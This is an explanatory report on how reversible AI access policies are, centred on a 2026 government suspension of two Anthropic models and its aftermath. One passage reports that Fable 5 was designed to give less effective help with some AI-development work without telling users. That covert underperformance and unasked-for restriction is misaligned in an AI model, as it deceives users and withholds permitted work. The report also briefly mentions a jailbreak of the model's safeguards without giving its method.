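# How reversible are AI policies on model access, chips, data centres and training?

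## What it means for an AI policy to be reversible

An AI policy is reversible to the degree that a government or company can undo it and restore the situation that came before. These policies govern who may use a model, who may buy or rent the chips that run it, where companies build data centres and how developers train their systems. Dropping a policy only sometimes restores the earlier situation, although supporters often say they can drop it if it goes badly. A customer who has moved to another supplier may stay there after the old supplier returns, and a file that thousands of people have copied remains on their disks even if the law changes.

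A policy lever is a decision that a government or developer can make to change who gets AI models or computing power, or how developers make models. Policy levers act on customers, data centres, training and the availability of models, and different people control each. Customers are the people, firms and public bodies that use a model. A provider can refuse to serve them, and a government can order it to refuse, but customers decide whether to come back afterwards. Data centres need land and electricity, which depend on local and national authorities. They also need investors' money and advanced chips, and exporting those chips to many destinations requires an American licence. Developers largely control training. They also largely control a model's availability for as long as they hold the only copies.

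### Training, hosting and publishing a model

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer starts with weights that produce nonsense and uses thousands of specialised chips to adjust them step by step until the model predicts text well. Further training shapes how the model answers questions and carries out tasks. The chips, software, data and procedures used in this process make up the developer's training pipeline. Training produces a set of files, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model or train it further.

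With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and users reach the model through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can withdraw the model from one customer or from everybody. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. The developer can later take down the download page, but it cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded. Similarly, a company with remote access to chips rents computing power over the internet without holding the hardware, and the owner can end the rental.

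### How American export controls work

An export control is a government rule that forbids the transfer of listed goods, software or technology to foreign people or places, or requires a licence for it. American controls matter especially for AI because American companies design most of the leading chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President control "dual-use" exports (those with both civilian and military uses) for reasons of national security and foreign policy, even when there is no emergency. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed regulations and decides licence applications.

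A licence requirement can depend on the item, the destination, the intended use or the buyer. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) describes a requirement that depends on the buyer. Exporters need a licence to send advanced computing items to any firm that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a listed group of countries that includes China, even if the firm operates elsewhere.

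BIS sets a policy for reviewing each type of licence application, and it can change that policy without changing the requirement to have a licence. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes such a change. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to ship high-performance AI chips to mainland China and Macau under a presumption of denial, which in effect barred the sales. Since 15 January, it has reviewed applications for some of these chips case by case, with strict conditions. Exporters of those chips still need a licence but are more likely to get one.

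BIS can also act on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that particular exports require a licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024), another law firm's note, groups these letters with other private notices, such as "red flag" letters, which generally oblige the recipient to resolve warning signs about a named foreign buyer or apply for a licence before shipping. A letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS can relax it with a second letter, so BIS can usually impose or ease a requirement faster this way than by rewriting a regulation.

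Export law developed around things that cross borders, so it fits hosted models badly. Sending a model's weights abroad is an ordinary transfer, and a January 2025 rule, summarised in Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), put controls on closed weights, those that a developer keeps to itself. A foreign user who types a question into a hosted model, by contrast, receives only an answer. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), three BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treat remote use of cloud software as not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Commerce Department departed from that position in June 2026 with a letter to the developer Anthropic, which then suspended two models worldwide. The letter claims that a model itself, as distinct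 from its weights or source code, is a controlled item and that access to it is an export, and Mayer Brown regards both claims as new. Until a court or Congress settles the matter, controls on hosted models have a weaker legal basis than controls on chips.

### Legal reversal and practical reversal

Legal reversal happens when a government or company formally withdraws or changes a rule, licence or policy. Practical reversal happens if and when actual conditions match the changed rule.

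Specialists in nuclear waste draw a similar distinction. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, uses "reversibility" for the ability to change earlier decisions while a country builds and fills an underground repository, and "retrievability" for the ability to get the waste back out. Bergen examines this scheme in a study of whether burial counts as a reversible technology, and sets two conditions for reversibility. Society must be able to stop developing and deploying the technology, and must be able to undo its undesirable outcomes. A government can stop a half-built data centre by revoking its permit, but that does not remove the concrete, the debt or the new power line.

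Practical reversal also tends to get harder with time. As a repository fills, workers seal the packages in and backfill the tunnels, and each step makes going back harder. Bergen takes from the economist Paul David the idea of "micro-irreversibilities", commitments that each take some effort or money to undo and that become harder to undo when they depend on one another. Users of AI services also accumulate such commitments. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reviews research on AI sovereignty, the control that countries and institutions have over the AI they depend on. Tran says that leaving a cloud provider may involve rewriting applications for a different API, moving large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring services, rebuilding customised models and retraining staff.

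A customer's switching cost is the money, time and risk it bears in such a move. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. After an interruption of service, lock-in can help the old supplier, because customers who had no time to move are likely to return. It can also hurt the old supplier, because customers who did move would have to bear the switching cost again to come back.

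Even the date of a legal reversal can be hard to determine. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the January 2025 rule. This is weaker than repeal, because an agency can resume enforcement without writing a new rule. The pause was also narrower than it may have seemed. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) points out that the licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters dates from November 2023 and remained in force. BIS issued its clarification on 31 May 2026, a year after the pause began. Anyone dating this reversal has to record the announcement and any later repeal separately, and check which older rules still apply.

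### Four measures

Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, argues that reversibility is a matter of degree, ranging from flexibility through rigidity and preclusion to absolute irreversibility. A decision's place on that scale depends on how long its impacts last, how much it costs to revoke, and how well a substitute can replace what was lost. For AI policy, these variables become measures of time, cost and what remains afterwards, and direction is a fourth measure.

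The time to legal reversal and the time to practical reversal should be measured separately. A ministry may repeal a rule in a week but wait years for buildings to change in response. Cost covers the money and effort of reversing. It matters who bears it, because the government that reverses a policy seldom has to migrate the software or write off the equipment itself.

The effects that remain afterwards include lost customers, copies of weights, skills engineers have acquired, and the installed base, meaning the chips, buildings or software that customers already have and use. Verbruggen's point about substitutes complicates this measure. If a provider loses a hospital as a customer and gains a bank that spends as much, its revenue has recovered, but the hospital has not come back. This counts as practical reversal if the aim was to restore the provider's income, but not if it was to restore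 the hospital's service.

The same policy lever can be easy to reverse when that means reopening something closed, and nearly impossible to reverse when it means closing something opened. A provider can restore a hosted model by switching its servers back on and waiting for users to return. A government that wants exported chips back needs the cooperation of whoever now has them. A new export ban would stop future shipments, but the chips already installed would keep running.

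### The value of keeping a choice open

If officials are unsure whether a policy will do harm and expect to know more in a year, how much is it worth to wait? Economists first worked out an answer for land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gave the environmental version of the argument, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it with two periods. An owner can develop a tract of land or preserve it, and nobody yet knows how large the later benefits of either choice will be. Development is permanent, so developing now settles both periods. If the owner preserves the land now, the second decision can wait until they have learned more.

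Write B1 and B2 for the benefits in the two periods, with 0 for preserving and 1 for developing, and E for the average over possible futures. If the owner preserves now and decides the rest after learning, the expected benefit is

B1(0) + E[max(B2(0), B2(1))],

because in each future the owner will pick whichever course turns out better. If the owner preserves now but fixes the second-period decision in advance, it is only

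B1(0) + max(E[B2(0)], E[B2(1)]),

the better of two averages. Deciding after learning can never do worse on average than deciding beforehand, and the difference between the two expressions is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. It is there even for an owner who does not mind risk.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, developed a parallel theory for business. A firm can build a factory today at a cost it will never recover, or wait and see how the price of its product changes. The chance to invest resembles a call option on a share, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy the share at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value as part of the cost of building. In both theories, option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

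According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, delaying a decision is valuable only when there is uncertainty, some irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. An online essay, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, adds that putting off an action often reduces its benefits and sometimes means missing the chance to act at all. Delay can also be irreversible itself. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but inaction also causes climate damage that can't be undone. Similarly, if a government keeps foreign buyers waiting for chips, they may settle on another supplier in the meantime.

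### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether a policy can be reversed. A government is deciding whether to open access to an AI system. Access brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 0.3 probability that it proves harmful, in which case it brings a loss of 40 in the second period instead. The government learns whether access is harmful just before the second period begins, even if it has not opened access.

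| Choice | Period one | Period two if harmless (0.7) | Period two if harmful (0.3) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open irrevocably | 10 | 10 | −40 | 5 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Open, with perfect reversal | 10 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| Open, with a share s of the harm surviving reversal | 10 | 10 | −40s | 17 − 12s |

Opening irrevocably is worth 10 + 7 − 12 = 5, and staying closed for good is worth 0. An official who ignored the chance to learn would compare only these two options and would open. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so an official who took the chance to learn into account would wait.

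The option value here is 2 or 7, depending on the definition. The OECD chapter compares waiting with the best commitment available today, which gives 7 − 5 = 2. Arrow and Fisher's formula compares it with staying closed for good, which gives 7 − 0 = 7. The environmental and business versions agree only when staying closed would be better than opening irrevocably, which is not the case here, although Fisher took them to be equivalent. Traeger (2014) later set out the exact relation in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Quasi-option value measures the value of learning for someone who has already decided to preserve, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures the net value of preserving.

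Now suppose the government can close access again as soon as it learns of the harm. If closing removes the harm completely, opening is worth 10 + 7 = 17, compared with 7 for waiting. If a share s of the harm survives, opening is worth 17 − 12s, which is more than 7 as long as s is below about 0.83. A government that could undo only a fifth of the harm would still do slightly better to open (7.4 against 7), because waiting gives up a certain gain of 10 in the first period. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* likewise finds that the option to disinvest later raises a firm's incentive to invest now.

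The limit is sensitive to the other numbers. If the possible loss is 100 instead of 40, opening is the better choice only while s is below one third. If the loss stays at 40 but closing adds a further loss of 10, the average payoff from opening falls by 3 and the limit drops to about 0.58.

Timing matters as much. The example assumes that the government learns of the harm before the second period begins. If it learned only after that period ended, closing would save nothing and opening would be worth 5 again. Bergen reports that the scholar Yannick Barthe raised a similar objection to the nuclear agency's scheme. Reasons to retrieve buried waste, such as a new technique for making it harmless, may take many decades to appear, and in the meantime retrieval becomes steadily more difficult.

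### What nobody knows in a real case

For an actual policy, each of these inputs has to be estimated. A company's revenue gives some idea of the gain per period, but not of the gain to its customers or the public. Informed people differ widely on the probability and size of the harm. Environmental economists have tried to measure option value itself, with mixed results. The OECD chapter cites work by Bulte and colleagues on Costa Rican forests, in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of what a forest is worth. It also cites a survey of only 158 people by Corrigan and colleagues about water quality in an Iowa lake, in which the cost of committing early came to more than three quarters of what people would pay.

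The share s is the hardest input to measure, because nobody can observe it until someone has tried a reversal and enough time has passed to see what came back. It can also change while a policy is in force, as customers sign contracts and copies spread.

Tran's review offers a way to judge reversibility in advance, though without numbers. Tran uses "retained option value" to mean the practical scope for changing course after an institution has committed resources, for example by modifying a system, moving to another provider or going back to a simpler process. Tran separates this scope from the authority to order a correction, and illustrates the difference with two imaginary hospitals. In one, an oversight committee can order the suspension of an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to keep its service going without the system, so the decision could be reversed legally but not in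 practice. In the other, moving to a new system would be technically easy, but no responsible body has to consider a well-founded complaint, so the hospital might never start the change.

The concept comes from a synthesis of 72 references that Tran selected for the purpose, and nobody has yet tested it against outcomes. It is still useful for ranking evidence. A migration that an institution has actually rehearsed, a funded continuity plan and staff who still know the old process are all much stronger evidence that a reversal would work than a list of other vendors or a clause that lets the customer end the contract. Maintaining such alternatives costs money every year and may make the service less efficient in the short run. Their value also depends on the time available, so a hospital that could change systems in a year may have no alternative if its supplier disappears over a weekend.

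## The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Less than five hours later, that evening, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The models came back on different terms, even though few AI policies should be easier to reverse. The models are hosted, so nobody had to recall copies or move hardware, and both sides said they wanted Fable 5 back on the market.

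### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix software weaknesses.

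Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

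On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called the company at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them up. It received the directive at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost access by about 10 pm.

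The two sides disagree about the hours before that. An official told Axios that the administration had spent much of early Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the warning came out of nowhere. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. On any of these accounts, the models went offline that evening because of a legal order, after a request had failed.

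### How a rule about foreign nationals reached everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the directive as an "is informed" letter. He ordered Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to the letter as quoted in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. He set no end date and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

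BIS can issue these letters quickly partly because few officials have to agree to them. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The Anthropic letter had no interagency review.

The letter applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule would cover a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa, as well as many of Anthropic's staff.

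Blocking whole countries would not have satisfied the order, because a foreign engineer in Seattle connects from an American address. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Many requests also reach a model through a customer's own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that internal tools, coding environments and automated agents could all be sending foreign employees' requests to the restricted models. Because any mistake could bring penalties, Anthropic cut off Americans too. A rule based on location, or one that gave Anthropic a few months to build identity checks, might have left most American users with access.

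There were other reasons to doubt the department's authority besides BIS's older opinions on cloud software. One regulation it relied on covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, focuses on the word "release". BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology stays hidden. Fable 5's weights and source code are likewise hidden from its users.

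According to the essay, the department's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay's counterargument is a comparison with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code, slowly and imperfectly, from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude that version from deemed exports. If the possibility of recovering source code does not make a finished program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

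No court has ruled on the argument. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The quick reversal helped Legion but ended a case in which a judge might have decided whether the government can issue such a directive again.

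### The dispute over the risk

The government feared that hostile users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, the model underneath. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call.

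Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. It tested older and weaker models, and several found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found according to Amazon's report. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw in only one case, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom Anthropic shared the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to what the report contained. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model proof against every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would, if applied as a standard, stop nearly all releases.

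Option value can justify a short pause to investigate a reported flaw, since officials could expect to know more within weeks. But the pause protects people in the meantime only if it denies attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could have got the same help throughout the suspension from models that stayed online, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. However, Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake in the dispute, and the government has not published its own assessment.

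### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by the Sunday after the shutdown. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, with officials reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass. The eventual settlement required less. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller automated system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

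In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 by exempting a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 American institutions on the list. The letter avoided the problem that had caused the worldwide shutdown, because Anthropic now had to check only whether a customer was on the list, not each user's nationality. Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

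So Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first, but only for a small, known group. The public had to wait for Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. On 30 June a third letter removed the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide on its own platforms on 1 July, and on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services soon afterwards.

Mythos 5 took longer than Fable 5 to return in full. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote on 1 July that both models were available to their respective users again. Anthropic, however, announced only that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about the wider Glasswing group, which included foreign partners. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends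 mixed signals* (2026) is consistent with Anthropic's account. The legal reversal on 30 June covered both models, but Anthropic continued to consult officials about who could have access to Mythos 5.

### What stayed changed

The June classifier made Fable 5 somewhat less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to a weaker model, at first Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the return, some users complained that coding was more restricted and that basic biology questions were blocked. The classifier probably explains only the first complaint, since Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions from the day of the model's original release.

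Some of this friction has lasted. In December 2026, Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* still told users to expect frequent model switches during routine cybersecurity work, even with the newer Fable 5.2. It also says that Anthropic charges for some blocked requests in the areas where its classifiers make the fewest mistakes, which do not include cybersecurity. But Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards were deliberately broad before the suspension too. Without figures for wrongly blocked requests before and after June, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the current friction comes from the settlement.

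Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's final letter as reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In its own announcement, the company also promised government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would supply staff and computing power for joint research and notify officials of significant jailbreaks. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years, so part of this continued existing practice, but the link to the licence requirement was new. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the department reserved the right to reimpose the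 requirement if Anthropic fails to meet its obligations or circumstances change.

On 9 June Anthropic could sell Fable 5 abroad without asking anyone's permission. By July it could do so again, but on the understanding that the government might withdraw permission. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". It also affects other developers. S&P Global reported that when a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that developers were now aware of BIS's power to restrict a model's spread.

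### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, accepted limits on new models without being ordered to. On 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 partly return, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of "trusted partners", at the government's request. The request came from two White House offices, and about 20 partners were to get access at first, according to Quartz (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI sending names and officials responding with feedback.

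OpenAI complied with the arrangement but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default. It said it had agreed because this seemed the best way to a wider release within weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay* reports that the Commerce Department approved a public launch after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

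The Anthropic order does not fully explain this delay. President Trump had already signed an executive order on 2 June calling for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government models for up to 30 days before release. Officials had worried about AI hacking since Anthropic first showed Mythos in April, and OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, as competitive with that early Mythos on one test of hacking ability. Still, OpenAI had seen from the letter to Anthropic what could happen to a company that refused a request.

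It is also hard for outsiders to see when informal limits of this kind are reversed. The executive order says that the scheme is not a mandatory licence. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that, in August, the White House had no plans to publish the framework it had drafted. If officials stopped asking for staggered releases, outsiders might learn of it only when a company launched a powerful model without one. In January 2025, by contrast, the same administration openly rescinded a Biden-era requirement that developers submit safety tests to the government.

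### Reversals that developers made alone

When developers withdraw or restrict models for their own reasons, they can change course without negotiating with officials. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, its consumer service. Many users were attached to GPT-4o's manner and complained. Altman said on 8 August that paying subscribers could keep it, and by 12 August all of them had it back. Free users did not regain access, while businesses that used GPT-4o through the API had never lost it.

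OpenAI, which had no flaw to fix and no agency to satisfy, brought GPT-4o back in five days, much less than the 18 days that the Claude suspension lasted. But on 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This second removal came six months after the first, with about two weeks' notice. Whatever the government does, customers can use a hosted model only while the provider is willing to run it.

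Anthropic also reversed a decision of its own two days after releasing Fable 5. It had designed the model to give less effective help with some work on building advanced AI, without telling the user. After an outcry, it promised to make these interventions visible. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Anthropic has not done so, and the December help page still lists this work among the requests that Fable may pass to another model. In August Anthropic loosened a different safeguard. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. Developers can therefore relax a classifier without withdrawing the model, but this change took several weeks of rewriting rules, consulting experts and retraining.

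Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership has lasted longer. In September 2025 the company barred businesses more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places where it does not sell its services, such as China. The rule applies wherever the subsidiary operates, and it closed a gap that had let Chinese groups buy access through companies registered elsewhere. In February 2026 Amodei said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The rule appears to have still been in force in June, when Axios reported that Anthropic was already voluntarily keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries.

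Anthropic could apply this rule without shutting down its service because the rule depends on who owns the customer organisation. Anthropic can check ownership when it signs a contract, and it can close accounts one at a time. It could lift the rule just as easily by changing its terms of service. But a Chinese-owned company that has built its products on another model since 2025 would have to pay to switch back, and would have reason to doubt that the new terms would last.

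### The speed of switching off and on

| Model | Who restricted it | Time until the restriction formally ended | When users had access again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department | 18 days | 1 July, a day after the order ended |
| Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | 14 days for listed organisations, 18 for the rest | By 30 June for a set of US organisations, later for others |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days or slightly less | 9 July, on general release |
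| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI | 1 day, when Altman promised its return | Within 5 days, for paying users |

Anthropic needed less than five hours to turn Fable 5 off and about a day to turn it back on. Nearly all of the 18 days went on reaching an agreement, and on building and testing the classifier that made it possible, rather than on the technical work of hosting the models. The suspension required only the government's decision, but restoring the models required the government and Anthropic to agree on what counted as safe enough.

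The 18-day suspension may also make such orders seem easier to reverse than they are. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and badly needed a settlement, and officials had said openly that they hoped Fable 5 would return. Lutnick's order had no expiry date, so the suspension could have lasted much longer if the developer had been smaller or the government had wanted the model gone for good. Even after service was restored, customers who had spent those weeks rebuilding their software around another model had to decide whether to come back.

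## Whether developers came back after the suspension

OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of AI models through a single connection, has one of the best public records of what customers did after the suspension. It publishes how many tokens each model handles. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and most providers charge by the token. Developers on OpenRouter can replace Claude with a rival by changing the model's name in their code, without signing a new contract, so customers who were ready to leave Anthropic over the suspension should have done so there first.

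Anthropic lost some of its share of OpenRouter's traffic in June, probably only partly because of the suspension. But its revenue kept growing through the summer. These data are totals of tokens and dollars and don't track individual customers, so they can't show how many people left because of the suspension and later returned.

### Anthropic's share in June

The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* adds up the tokens that OpenRouter's customers sent to each company's models in the four weeks around the suspension. The shares below are percentages.

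| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | GLM (Z.ai) | DeepSeek | MiniMax | Tencent | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1 | 0 | 28.9 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 10.5 |
| 9–15 | 20.7 | 0 | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.2 | 8.7 |
| 16–22 | 17.7 | 4.7 | 25.3 | 11.6 | 11.3 | 7.7 |
| 23–29 | 17.6 | 6.7 | 22.1 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 7.3 |

Anthropic released Fable 5 at the start of the second week and withdrew it on the fourth day. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% to 17.6%, while GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7%. According to the post, GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

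Changes in share alone don't show whether GLM's users came from Anthropic. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that was not suspended, lost 4.3 percentage points over the same two weeks, compared with Anthropic's 3.1. Tencent, DeepSeek and Google also lost share. GLM's users could have come from any of these companies or been new to OpenRouter. Total traffic also grew, from about 24 trillion tokens in the first week to 32 trillion in the last. Anthropic's volume fell by about 5% between the launch week and the end of June, to roughly 5.6 trillion tokens, but was still about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out.

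The launch of a new model also fits GLM's rise better than the suspension does. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June and published its weights the next day. An earlier model, GLM-5.1, was already on sale when Fable 5 went offline on the evening of Friday 12 June. From Saturday to Monday, GLM-5.1 handled between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, less than its usual 63 billion, so developers who lost Fable 5 were not switching to GLM in large numbers. Its usage jumped to 231 billion tokens on the day GLM-5.2 was announced and 345 billion the day after. By 19 June it had dropped back to 67 billion as GLM-5.2 took over, and GLM-5.2 then settled at about 300 billion a day. The suspension may still have made developers more willing to try GLM-5.2.

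The "zero" appears only because the weekly table leaves out GLM-5.1. With that model included, GLM rose from a little over 1% in the launch week to about 7% at the end of the month, which is still a large jump. Its exact size is uncertain because Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* repeats an estimate from June of about 570 billion tokens a day for Z.ai, well above the roughly 330 billion in the post's daily figures.

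Price gave developers another reason to try GLM-5.2. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper from Italy's central bank, lists Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, and GLM-5.2 at $1.40 and $4.40. Prices per token can mislead, because some models use more tokens to finish the same job. But GLM-5.2 also cost less in total on one standard set of tests, at $712 compared with $3,753 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $5,631 for Fable 5.

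Few customers can have come to depend on Fable 5 after three days. The research firm Forrester similarly reasoned that Anthropic's direct loss was limited because businesses had not yet built the model deeply into their systems. Customers could also fall back on Opus 4.8.

Some of the post's dates are wrong. It gives 3 July as the date access returned, two days later than Anthropic's announcement, and it puts GLM-5.2's release one day after the shutdown, although its own calendar shows a gap of four days. Neither mistake changes the weekly shares, but the second makes the two events look more closely connected than they were. A bigger limitation is that the figures stop on 29 June, the day before the government lifted the order, so they cannot show whether developers came back.

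### The months after 1 July

Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' applications to many AI developers. The suspension did not visibly reduce Anthropic's share of spending through the gateway, which had been above 60% in every month since December 2025. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) puts that share at 61% in June, and TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* puts it at 65.1% in July. Anthropic's share of tokens was 32% in June and 30% in July.

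Customers did not desert Anthropic after the suspension. On OpenRouter, they spent more on its models than on Google's until 30 November, when Google took its first lead of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites Financial Times figures that put Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. Revenue might have grown faster without the suspension.

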